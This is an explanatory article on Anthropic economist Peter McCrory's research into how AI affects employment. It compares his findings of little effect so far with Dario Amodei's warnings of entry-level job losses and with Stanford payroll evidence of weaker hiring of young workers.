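# Peter McCrory on AI, jobs and entry-level workers

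## McCrory's job, his data and Amodei's warning

Peter McCrory, an economist, leads economic research at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He studies which parts of their work people give to Claude and whether the workers most affected are losing their jobs. So far he has concluded that AI has changed tasks a good deal but has had very little effect on employment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned since May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

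McCrory worked as a research associate at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and earned a doctorate in economics at Berkeley in 2021, according to his academic CV. He then spent a year as a US economist at J.P. Morgan before joining LinkedIn, where, according to his website, he came to lead labor research using the company's own data about workers and firms.

He does similar work at Anthropic, using Claude's usage records instead of LinkedIn profiles. Journalists called him head of economics through July 2026; by September his title was chief economist. The team's page, Anthropic's *Economics*, lists research papers, grants to outside researchers, and the Anthropic Economic Index, a recurring set of reports and public data on what people use Claude for.

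In his reported remarks at a Harvard forum on 23 September 2026, McCrory spoke as an adviser inside Anthropic and did not claim to be independent of it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026), he wants to help the company see the "public benefit versus commercial trade-offs" in its decisions. He also wants to find out whether it can deliberately steer its technology toward helping workers instead of replacing them, and admitted that he does not know if it can. He said his team's research should let society make choices that Anthropic ought not to make alone.

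Anthropic's interests could bias his findings in either direction. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) pointed out that the company gains from portraying its technology as revolutionary, because that draws users and investors. It presumably also gains when its economists report that the product has not put people out of work. Outsiders can check part of his work because Anthropic publishes its exposure scores for each task and occupation, which McCrory tests against the Current Population Survey, the monthly government household survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate. They can rerun that comparison, but not the sorting of private Claude conversations that produced the scores.

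### Tasks, exposure and how to calculate it

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. In the model behind Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, AI may leave a task unchanged, augment it, automate it or create new tasks. The standard list of tasks for the United States is O*NET, a Labor Department database that covers around 800 occupations. For example, AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom, so it affects only part of a teacher's job.

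Automation here means handing a whole task to the AI. Augmentation means working on the task with the AI, such as by revising a draft together or asking for feedback. These terms describe how a person or firm uses AI, not who keeps a job. At Harvard, the economist Jason Furman asked McCrory which label would apply if a model replaced Furman's research assistant. McCrory said both would, since the model would augment Furman's work and displace the assistant.

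Two measures of exposure build on this, and the older one is theoretical. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a large language model could at least double the speed of a task. They scored the task 1 if the model could do so alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. The weakness of such a score is that people may never use a model for tasks it could speed up. Authorizing drug refills scores 1, but Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) report in *Labor market impacts of AI* that they had not seen Claude do it. Laws, missing software or the need for a human check can delay uses that are technically feasible.

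Massenkoff and McCrory therefore proposed observed exposure, which counts a feasible task only if enough work-related use of it appears in Claude's traffic. They give fully automated use full weight and augmentative use half weight, then average over the occupation's tasks, weighting each by the time workers spend on it.

Take an invented occupation, a records clerk:

| Task | Share of time | What Claude does | Weight | Contribution |
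|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering data from forms | 40% | Automates it | 1 | 40 points |
| Answering complaints by letter | 30% | Assists | 0.5 | 15 points |
| Serving visitors at the counter | 30% | Nothing | 0 | 0 points |

The clerk's observed exposure is 0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.55, or 55%. If a language model alone could double the speed of both the data entry and the letters, the clerk's theoretical exposure would be 70%. The gap is often far wider in real occupations. Massenkoff and McCrory put theoretical exposure at 94% and observed exposure at 33% across computer and mathematical jobs.

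This example simplifies the paper's formula. Real tasks involve a mix of automated and assisted use, and Massenkoff and McCrory also had to decide how much use is enough to count and how to treat very similar tasks. They acknowledge "judgment calls" at every step. One is the half weight. At a quarter weight the clerk would score 47.5%, and at full weight 70%. They report that the ranking of occupations hardly changes when they make these choices differently. This supports comparing the most exposed workers with the least exposed, but it gives less support to the 55% figure itself, because the scores could change considerably while the ranking stayed the same.

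The inputs are also dated. The feasibility ratings assume a language model from early 2023, which could take in about 2,000 words and had no information about recent events. A task that such a model could not speed up scores zero and is left out of the measure, even if people now use Claude for it every day. The usage data in the March 2026 paper end in November 2025 and cover only Claude, so they leave out work done with other companies' models. This suggests that the published scores understate how much work AI does today.

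A score of 55% helps researchers decide where to look first. It does not mean that 55% of clerks will lose their jobs. Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) described the project as an early-warning system, and Massenkoff and McCrory wrote that they wanted to lay the groundwork "before meaningful effects have emerged".

### McCrory's public statements in order

- 2025: With Alex Tamkin, a colleague at Anthropic, McCrory published a paper that estimates productivity gains from Claude conversations.
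- 15 January 2026: He told Axios that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks people bring to it, which makes human oversight more valuable.
- 5 March 2026: Massenkoff and McCrory introduced observed exposure and reported limited evidence of any effect on employment.
- 16 April 2026: He took questions about AI and the job market on a public radio podcast, in Marketplace's *Anthropic’s head of economics answers our questions about AI* (2026).
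- July 2026: In a long essay on X he wrote that he saw no significant impact on the US labor market and expected none on unemployment within a year, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*.
- 23 September 2026: At the Harvard forum he said he expects AI to widen inequality between workers, because higher-paid people are the main adopters, according to The Harvard Crimson.
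- 16 October 2026: With Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, he reported that junior positions make up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring.

He also gave a joint interview in 2026 with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark to the journalists Joe Weisenthal and Tracy Alloway. According to The Transcript Desk's summary in *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, they discussed how the models are improving fast while their abilities spread much more slowly through the economy.

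### Amodei's warning and its later versions

Amodei made his best-known prediction in May 2025, in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He told the reporters that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. The wording is the reporters' summary. It contains three predictions that can come true or fail independently.

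Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, with technology, finance, law and consulting named as examples. He also warned that unemployment could rise across the whole economy. The US rate was 4.2% in June 2026, so even the bottom of his range would more than double it, to about the level reached in the recession of 2007–2009. His timeframe, one to five years from May 2025, ends between May 2026 and May 2030. The early date has passed without such a rise, and the late one is still more than three years away. His wording leaves it unclear whether the timeframe applies to the job losses as well as the unemployment. He said only that these things "could" happen and attached no probability to any of them.

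According to the same article, Amodei and others feared that companies would first stop opening new positions, then stop refilling vacated ones, and only then replace existing workers. In that sequence, trouble would appear in hiring before it appeared in unemployment. Amodei also expected companies to move from augmentation to automation within "as little as a couple of years or less". He presented the Economic Index, the source of the usage data McCrory now uses to report calm, as part of his response, saying "The first step is warn."

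In November 2025 Amodei repeated the message on the television program *60 Minutes*, where, according to Lichtenberg, he spoke of AI replacing entry-level consultants, lawyers and financial analysts.

Amodei went further in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes humanity as entering a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Lichtenberg quotes him as calling AI a "general labor substitute for humans", one that would displace people at lower skill levels first and then work upward, and that might leave a lasting underclass of people who are unemployed or very badly paid. This changes his argument, because workers displaced by a machine have usually moved to another kind of job, and a general substitute could do those jobs too. The argument rests on a forecast, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that AI will be "better than humans at essentially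 everything" within a few years if progress continues at its present pace, which Amodei grants is not certain.

By May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful. If AI automates 90% of a job, he argued, people do the remaining 10%, and that part "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", with ten times the productivity. The arithmetic is right for a worker who goes from spending a tenth of the week on that part to spending all of it there. But the firm still needs all its staff only if customers want ten times the output. If they want five times as much, half the staff is enough. Lichtenberg connects the argument to the Jevons paradox, in which people may use more of a resource in total when it becomes cheaper to use. He adds that such an adjustment takes time, while Amodei has repeatedly said that AI is moving faster than any earlier technology of its kind. Amodei did not promise a good outcome.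 In remarks that Fortune (2026) reported on 5 May, he said companies "have a choice". They can do the same with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the same resources, which "requires creativity".

Amodei warned of job losses again in June, in an essay titled "Policy on the AI Exponential", but press reports dropped some of his wording. Business Today (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "still causes significant enduring job loss". *Dario Amodei Reiterates AI Job Loss Warning, Calls for Urgent Government Action* quotes him more fully. He called this a "decent possibility", even if society works to ease the transition, and said that it "may be an intrinsic property of the technology". The June claim is therefore hedged, and it differs from the May 2025 claim because it concerns how long the losses would last and gives no percentage or date.

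In the same essay, Amodei denied that he was trying to be a "prophet of doom" and said he wanted governments and companies to have time to adapt, Fortune (2026) reported. He asked for better data on displacement, incentives to keep people employed, and a universal basic income if demand for labor falls permanently. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) covers how he would pay for it. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), published alongside the essay, repeats that some displacement may be intrinsic to the technology, "though we cannot say how much", and cites Massenkoff and McCrory's paper among its evidence. A companion text, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes measures for an economy with 5% or 10% unemployment. The 5% level is less than a percentage point above the June 2026 rate, and 10% is the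 low end of Amodei's original range.

Amodei's reported remarks since then have been milder or less specific. On 25 November 2026, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported his warning that AI could replace "some" entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. "Some" is the newspaper's word, so it may not mean that he has retreated from "half". *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*, a brief EconoTimes report of 7 December, says he believes the risk to employment may limit how quickly the United States deploys AI, but opposes a pause by the American industry alone.

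## Why McCrory says AI has changed tasks more than it has cut jobs

McCrory's claim that AI has not raised unemployment rests mainly on a comparison of two groups of workers in his March 2026 paper with Massenkoff. The first is the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI, such as computer programmers (75%) and data entry clerks (67%). The second is the 30% with no observed exposure, such as cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics. Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey to track unemployment in both groups. If AI were displacing people, unemployment should have risen more in the first group than in the second after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

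They chose unemployment because it comes closest to measuring harm. An unemployed person wants a job and has not found one. A drop in job advertisements may matter less, since jobseekers may find openings in a related occupation. The survey also asks unemployed people about their last job, so researchers can assign them to an exposure group.

Before ChatGPT existed, the exposed workers earned 47% more on average than the unexposed, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, against 4.5% of the unexposed. Because the groups were so different, comparing their unemployment rates directly would reveal little about AI. Massenkoff and McCrory instead compared how much each rate had changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unemployment rose from 3.0% to 3.4% in the exposed group and from 6.0% to 6.3% in the unexposed group. Subtracting the second rise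 from the first removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as higher interest rates. The remaining 0.1 percentage points would be the estimated effect of exposure.

They found that, on average, the gap has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. They estimated slightly higher unemployment among exposed workers, but the difference is too small to distinguish from zero. They also tried cutoffs for "exposed" ranging from the top half of workers to the top 5%, and at each one unemployment in the exposed group stayed flat or fell relative to the others. They found no clear effect among workers aged 22 to 25, or when they replaced the survey with Labor Department data on people claiming unemployment insurance.

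### How large a loss the test would catch

How much a finding of no significant difference shows depends on how small a difference the test could detect. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their test would detect a gap of about 1 percentage point. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) lists 6.9 million unemployed Americans at a rate of 4.0%, which implies a labor force of about 170 million. The exposed quarter is roughly 43 million people, and 1% of them is about 430,000. So a few hundred thousand exposed workers could lose their jobs to AI without the test reliably detecting it.

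The job losses Amodei warns of would be far larger. Massenkoff and McCrory imagine that the most exposed 10% of workers all lose their jobs. Those workers make up 40% of the most exposed quarter, so unemployment in that quarter would rise from 3% to 43%. They estimate that unemployment across the whole economy would rise from 4% to 13% (adding 10 points to 4% gives 14%). Even that is in the lower part of Amodei's 10–20% range.

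The table compares that example with others. The overall rates in the second and third rows and the exposed quarter's rates in the last row are rough calculations that assume nobody outside the exposed quarter loses a job.

| Scenario | Unemployment in the most exposed quarter | Unemployment overall |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3% | 4% |
| Smallest gap the test would detect | 4% | about 4.25% |
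| "Great Recession for white-collar workers" | 6% | about 4.75% |
| Most exposed 10% all lose their jobs | 43% | 13% |
| Amodei's range | 27–67% | 10–20% |

In Massenkoff and McCrory's milder scenario, a white-collar recession, unemployment among exposed workers would double, as it did for the whole country in 2007–2009. The scenario shows why they compare exposed workers with others instead of watching the headline rate. The overall rate would rise by only about three quarters of a point, which an ordinary slowdown could also cause, but the gap between the two groups would widen by three times the amount required for their test to detect it. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, also raised the possibility of such a recession in a speech (Fortune, 2026).

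### The July 2026 essay

The March paper shows that exposed workers have not fallen behind, but does not explain why. McCrory offered an explanation in July in an essay on X titled "Why hasn't AI increased unemployment?". His X profile states that the views are his own. The host of the technology podcast The AI Daily Brief read much of the essay aloud in *Why AI Hasn’t Increased Unemployment, According to Anthropic* (2026).

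McCrory first argued that the labor market was healthy. Unemployment stood at 4.2% in June, there was roughly one opening for each unemployed person, and new claims for unemployment insurance had been low for four years. He then addressed the possibility that AI is still too small to matter. He wrote that about 20% of firms use it in at least one business function, rising to 40% in the information sector. Productivity growth had also picked up, from 1.6% a year in the four years before the pandemic to 2.0% a year since 2022. This is weaker support than the adoption figures because, according to Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), a summary of McCrory's essay, the gains are more modest in total factor productivity, which measures output relative to the labor and capital used.

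He also reran the March comparison with newer government data and got the same result. Job advertisements for software engineers have risen more than the average for other jobs since May 2025, according to a Chinese account of the essay, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026). His one exception was young workers, whose hiring in exposed occupations has weakened.

#### No occupation is fully automated

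McCrory says AI has so far been "skill-biased" and "labor-augmenting", meaning that it makes workers more productive, especially skilled ones. His first piece of evidence is that there is no occupation in O*NET for which Claude systematically handles every task. The tasks it doesn't handle often involve dealing with people or the physical world. He argues that these tasks limit how much AI can raise output, and that the people who do them become more valuable.

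The records clerk from the earlier example spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week entering data, 12 answering letters and 12 at the counter. If Claude takes over the data entry and halves the time spent on letters, the same work takes 18 hours, so the clerk can do 2.2 times as much. If Claude later answers the letters without the clerk's help, the work takes 12 hours and the clerk can do 3.3 times as much. Further improvements in data entry or letters can't raise that figure, because visitors still need someone at the counter.

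But by the same arithmetic, some clerks could lose their jobs. An office with ten clerks, and no more forms, letters or visitors than before, would now need only four and a half clerks' worth of hours. The occupation survives because of the work at the counter, but all ten clerks would keep their jobs only if demand for their work grew or they took on new tasks.

McCrory says the tasks that make up a job are not fixed. New technology has often changed them, and he thinks AI is broadening what people can do. In a survey of 81,000 Claude users, those who felt more productive commonly explained that they could take on more kinds of work. This fits his account, but the survey covered only people who chose to use Claude, and it provides little evidence about colleagues whom a firm no longer needs.

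Evidence from firms is more useful here because it covers hiring directly. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) found that companies that adopt more AI tend to hire people instead of replacing them. This supports McCrory's view without relying on Anthropic's data. It doesn't prove that AI caused the hiring, since companies that are already growing may also be quicker to buy new tools.

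#### Hard work needs direction and checking

McCrory also argues that people still have to direct the most complex work and judge the results. He gave his own job as an example in a March interview with Fortune, which also appears as Allwork.Space's *Anthropic’s Top Economist Explains What AI’s Rapid Skills Growth Means* (2026). He divides his work into asking the right question, implementing the analysis and evaluating the result. Claude increasingly handles the implementation by downloading the data, running the statistics and writing a summary. In one case he had it analyze survey data on AI exposure and the business cycle. Some of its results were wrong, but he could tell that it had estimated the wrong model and have it try again.

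The example partly supports McCrory, because an economist who could not spot the error would have ended up with a bad result. But senior economists have usually given implementation to assistants, and one person may be able to check far more analyses than they could produce. The need for an evaluator therefore protects McCrory's job more than an assistant's.

McCrory's broader evidence comes from Claude's records, which his team used to estimate how many years of schooling a person would need to understand each prompt and each response. The two estimates rise together very closely across tasks and countries. McCrory takes this to mean that users need expertise to get expert work out of Claude. Another possible reading is that experts ask harder questions and Claude replies at the level of the question. The correlation alone cannot show how well Claude would have done with a less expert user.

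His evidence on success rates partly addresses that doubt. Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, show that people gave it increasingly valuable tasks over seven months. They mostly made the planning decisions and left the implementation to Claude. Those who knew more about the subject succeeded more often and recovered more reliably when Claude made a mistake. Practice also seems to help, since people with six months' experience of Claude had more successful conversations. McCrory argued in the essay that practice would not make this difference if Claude could do the work well without help.

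McCrory expects skill in delegating and evaluating to become more valuable, and pure coding skill to become less so. He says AI can reliably do the core work of technical writers, data entry workers, customer support representatives and computer programmers. He has seen no rise in unemployment among them so far, but the government expects exposed occupations to grow more slowly through 2034. Massenkoff and McCrory found that projected growth over the decade is 0.6 points lower for each additional 10 points of observed exposure, a slight relationship.

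#### Weak links

Finally, McCrory extends the example of the clerk's counter to the whole economy, drawing on a paper by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones. They argue that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". McCrory argues that as long as some of these tasks, or weak links, remain, workers can keep a large share of national income even if AI automates most other tasks very quickly.

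In software, for example, coding agents increased lines of code 10 to 20 times, according to figures he cites, but software releases rose by only 30% and people's use of the applications did not grow. Testing, design and decisions about what to build still depend on people. The figures may also mean that programmers have kept their jobs partly because AI has not yet produced much more finished software. If AI takes over testing and design too, this reason to expect stable employment will weaken.

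### The one-year forecast and its exception

McCrory expects AI models to become "much better" and productivity to grow faster as a result. Even so, he doesn't expect unemployment to be "noticeably higher" in July 2027, at least not because of AI.

McCrory's forecast is about AI's effect on unemployment, so a rise for other reasons, such as a recession, would not prove him wrong. A stable unemployment rate would be only partial evidence that he is right. The fairest test is probably the one he already uses, the gap between exposed and unexposed workers. Another sign to watch for, from the Chinese account, is a fall in the value of human expertise when people work with AI agents.

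The main exception he sees is AI that automates innovation. Unlike a steam engine, AI may help to build its successors. In otherwise standard economic models, automating innovation can lead to infinite growth in finite time, which economists call a singularity. McCrory thinks this will not happen if some essential tasks are never automated, whether for technical reasons or because society does not allow it. He also allows for the less dramatic possibility that agents able to carry out long, complex and valuable tasks without help will stop making human expertise more valuable.

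Neither leads him to expect higher unemployment within the year, though he thinks there may be clearer signs by then of AI improving itself. His forecast therefore depends on a delay between better models and lost jobs, and he does not claim to know how long it will last. In March he told TechCrunch that displacement could come "very quickly".

### Objections to the test

Many kinds of harm would leave the unemployment rate unchanged. A firm may decide not to fill a vacancy. A programmer may take a worse-paid job, and someone who gives up looking for work leaves the labor force and no longer counts as unemployed. The investor Trace Cohen similarly argued, in response to the essay, that the effects may appear first as fewer junior roles and slower replacement of people who leave.

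Massenkoff and McCrory accept part of this. They point out that many young people looking for a first job have no previous occupation in the survey and so belong to neither group, which is why they examined hiring separately. In his essay, McCrory partly addresses the concern about people who stop looking by noting that the share of prime-working-age people with a job is close to its highest level in decades. That share would fall if many of them gave up looking for work, whether or not they counted as unemployed. But it would not reveal a loss concentrated in a few occupations, and neither it nor the unemployment test covers pay.

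The test would also miss a rise in unemployment across all workers. Programmers who lose their jobs spend less in restaurants, and some may compete for work that cooks or bartenders now do. Unemployment would then rise in both groups, and the gap between them would understate the damage. Massenkoff and McCrory say they would not attribute a parallel rise to AI, because AI still leaves many tasks untouched. That is reasonable while 30% of workers have no observed exposure, but it would be less so if AI became the general substitute for labor that Amodei describes.

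The two groups may also respond differently to an ordinary slowdown. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among unexposed workers, who are more likely to work in person. McCrory describes the period since 2022 as the largest US labor market slowdown on record outside a recession. If that slowdown hit cooks and mechanics harder than office workers, it could have hidden some of the damage AI did to office workers. The similar trends in the two groups are evidence against a large effect from AI, but they cannot rule out a smaller one masked by the slowdown.

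The test's reliance on Claude usage data is another problem. Three to four in ten conversations on Claude's website concern coding, McCrory told Fortune, while coding-related occupations employ 3% of the workforce. An occupation that mostly uses another company's model could score too low and be counted as unexposed. The comparison group would then include some affected workers, which would tend to shrink any difference between the groups. Massenkoff and McCrory say their method can include usage data from other sources. Without such data, the test is best at detecting job losses in occupations where people use Claude.

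Some outside research agrees with McCrory's. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes AI's effect on overall employment as likely small, though AI may be part of the reason new graduates are struggling. But researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, call findings from current data "necessarily weak signals about the future". The economist Pedro Serodio, quoted in the magazine The Argument, warned that overall figures may take a long time to reflect AI's effects because people are adopting it so fast.

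McCrory largely agrees. At Harvard in September, he said that the range of tasks models can complete on their own doubles about every four to seven months, according to 赵, in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*. At that pace, a comparison based on usage from November 2025 soon describes older models. He and Massenkoff still have reason to distrust predictions of large job losses. A well-known study classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to moving abroad, and a decade later most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate. They plan to repeat their comparison as new data come in.

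His team has also modeled the effects of more capable AI. In the scenarios Anthropic published in September, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal rate of economic growth. Knowledge workers fare badly only when growth is faster than any on record. This is a reason to expect moderate progress to be manageable, but it follows from the model's assumptions, not from observed data.

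### The forecast against the latest figures

Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.2% in June, so McCrory's forecast has held for four months. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributed the latest fall to some 178,000 people leaving the labor force rather than to job growth. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Over the year, the labor force shrank by 1 million, and hourly pay rose by 3%, less than inflation at 3.7%.

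Economists disagreed about what this meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" and saw an economy at or near full employment, with few people left to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described a market with little hiring or firing. These figures don't link the departures or the weak pay to AI. They do show that the unemployment rate can fall while finding a job gets no easier, which is a reason not to judge McCrory's forecast by that rate alone.

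Fortune's Lichtenberg concluded in July that the essay "undermines the specific magnitude and timeline" of Amodei's original warning. He argued that if AI were already replacing entry-level lawyers, consultants and analysts at the pace Amodei described, unemployment in exposed occupations should have begun to diverge. He is right that nothing on the scale of Amodei's warning has happened so far, since it would easily have shown up in the test. But he goes further than the evidence allows on timing, because even if McCrory's forecast proves correct in July 2027, almost three years of Amodei's five will remain.

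## Entry-level workers and white-collar exposure

In Massenkoff and McCrory's ranking, computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Customer service representatives come second, because companies increasingly connect Claude to their own software to do the main tasks of that job. Data entry keyers score 67%, and financial analysts are also near the top. Most of these are desk jobs, which is consistent with the most exposed workers earning 47% more than unexposed workers. They are also 16 percentage points more likely to be women and almost twice as likely to be Asian.

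They also tend to be older, although Amodei's warning is about entry-level jobs. Each score applies to a whole occupation, so a new programmer and one with twenty years' experience both get 75%. If beginners do more of the routine work that Claude handles well, the score understates their exposure and overstates that of their senior colleagues. To study beginners separately, researchers have to split the employment data by age.

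### Why a high score is not a forecast of job loss

Economists disagree about how much of a job AI has to take over before employers need fewer people, and Massenkoff and McCrory mention three views. Gans and Goldfarb argue that if every task in a job depends on the others, employment may change only once AI has reached all of them, so a programmer at 75% exposure could be safe. Hampole and colleagues find that higher average exposure reduces demand for workers, but that this can be offset when AI affects only a few of their tasks. Autor and Thompson focus on how much expertise the remaining tasks require. If AI takes over the easy tasks, the job may pay better but employ fewer people.

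McCrory gave examples in his March 2026 interview with Fortune, which Allwork.Space republished. A real estate manager can hand administrative work to Claude and spend more time negotiating or attending community meetings. A microbiologist can have it analyze data but still has to collect the samples. Data entry workers are in a weaker position, since Claude reliably does their main task.

Official projections show slightly slower job growth in occupations with higher observed exposure. Projected growth between 2024 and 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower for each 10 points of exposure, so an occupation at 75% would grow about 4.5 points less than one at zero, which is far from losing half its jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory found no such link with theoretical exposure, and they take this as some support for their own measure. The support is modest because, as they also note, the government's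 projections have been only slightly more accurate than assuming past trends would continue.

### The fall in hiring among young workers

The Current Population Survey interviews the same people in consecutive months, so Massenkoff and McCrory could count the workers aged 22 to 25 who reported a job they had not held a month earlier, and compare exposed with unexposed occupations. The rates at which young workers started jobs in the two groups diverged in 2024. About 2% of young workers a month still start a job in an unexposed occupation, but the share starting one in a highly exposed occupation has dropped by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, young workers' job-finding rate in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022. There was no such drop among workers over 25.

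The 14% is a fall in how often young people start these jobs, not in how many have one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 out of every 10,000 young people used to start an exposed job each month. After a 14% fall, 172 would. The other 28 are not necessarily unemployed, because they may have stayed in the job they had, found a different kind of work or gone back to school. Surveys are also prone to errors in recording job changes. The result is barely statistically significant, which counts for less because Massenkoff and McCrory ran several tests. It would be weak evidence on its own, but a much larger dataset shows a similar pattern.

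### The payroll study

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. They follow a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They rank occupations by theoretical exposure, divide them into fifths and track employment in each fifth by age.

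The economists first published their results in August 2025, reporting that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to others. With data through September 2025, the figure was 16%. Both estimates adjusted for other changes at each firm. In their August 2026 revision, they switched to a simpler comparison, which puts employment of young workers in exposed occupations 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers.

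The 19% compares young workers' employment in the exposed jobs with what it would be if those jobs had grown like the others, so it is larger than the share of jobs lost. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100 exposed jobs that young people held in 2022, there are now 89, which is 19% less than the 110 there would be if those jobs had grown like the others. Roughly half of that gap is lost jobs, and the rest is growth that didn't happen.

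The gap was 15% in July 2025 by the same method, and it widened to 19% over the next eleven months. Comparing 19% with the older 13% figure would exaggerate the change because the older figure was calculated with a different method.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employment at these firms rose about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. This agrees with McCrory's finding that AI has not caused widespread job losses.

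The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, which is the first stage of the sequence Amodei feared in 2025. Young workers already in exposed jobs did not leave them any faster. Separations, which include layoffs and resignations, became less common everywhere, and they fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mostly automate tasks with Claude from those where they mostly work alongside it. Young workers' employment fell where automation was common, but not where people mainly used Claude to assist them. Among workers over 40, assisted use was associated with slightly higher employment. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, since there is no obvious reason to expect a general slump in office hiring to vary with how people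 use Claude.

### Interest rates, remote work and education

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the 2025 version of the study was wrong about the cause. They attribute the harm to young workers to the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases, which began in March 2022. Google, like Anthropic, sells AI and has something to gain from the conclusion that AI is not taking jobs, but that is not a reason to ignore the economists' evidence.

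Their best argument is about timing. Almost half the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, only seven months after ChatGPT came out. OpenAI did not offer companies a version with security guarantees until that August, and in late 2023 fewer than 10% of large firms planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months. Job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI had peaked in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Advertisements for junior and senior positions then fell roughly in parallel, which one would not expect if AI were replacing only juniors.

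They also object to the narrow age group. In an occupation with 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65, a year with no hiring or layoffs would shrink the group aged 22 to 25 from 400 to 300, or by 25%, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. A group in its forties would stay the same size because younger colleagues move into it. A hiring freeze that applies equally to all ages can therefore look as if it singles out young workers.

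Aging alone cannot explain the payroll result, because it would shrink the young group in unexposed occupations too. But it would magnify a slowdown that hit exposed occupations harder, and Iscenko and Curto Millet believe such a slowdown occurred. They consider information, finance and professional services especially sensitive to borrowing costs. These sectors employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth and under 2% in the least exposed fifth.

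Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates and for other possible causes. The table gives their estimates of how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed.

| Adjustment | Relative change in employment |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
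| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates make almost no difference here, but the measure of sensitivity to them comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies or banks.

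They have a better reply in what happened later. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, but by November 2022 they had returned to about their 2018–2019 position. If the decline were only the end of a boom, it should have stopped there. It continued for more than three years, including a period when interest rates had stopped rising and begun to fall. Iscenko and Curto Millet's job advertisement data end in August 2025, so they do not cover most of the year in which the gap grew from 15% to 19%. Interest rates probably explain part of the early decline, but they do not explain the recent widening well.

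Education is a bigger problem for the payroll study. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the estimate, and with all three adjustments it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt educated young workers, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. There isn't enough evidence in the data to tell which explanation is right.

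The payroll firms may also be unrepresentative. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13 points at these firms. It grew by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the true growth there could be zero. Most of this difference comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources give similar figures, 23 and 21 points, although the survey's is imprecise. Those sectors include the technology, finance, law and consulting jobs that Amodei named, so the evidence of a decline is stronger for white-collar beginners than for young workers in general.

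McCrory accepts that hiring has weakened but has not settled on a cause. In his July essay, according to Lichtenberg, he called the softer hiring of young workers in exposed roles consistent with the Stanford research. A month earlier, on the *Odd Lots* podcast, he gave more weight to other explanations. He said the unusually large slowdown in the labor market made it hard for graduates to "gain a foothold", according to The Transcript Desk. He replied "Exactly" when Joe Weisenthal suggested that a 2021 hiring boom in the same occupations might have distorted the comparison.

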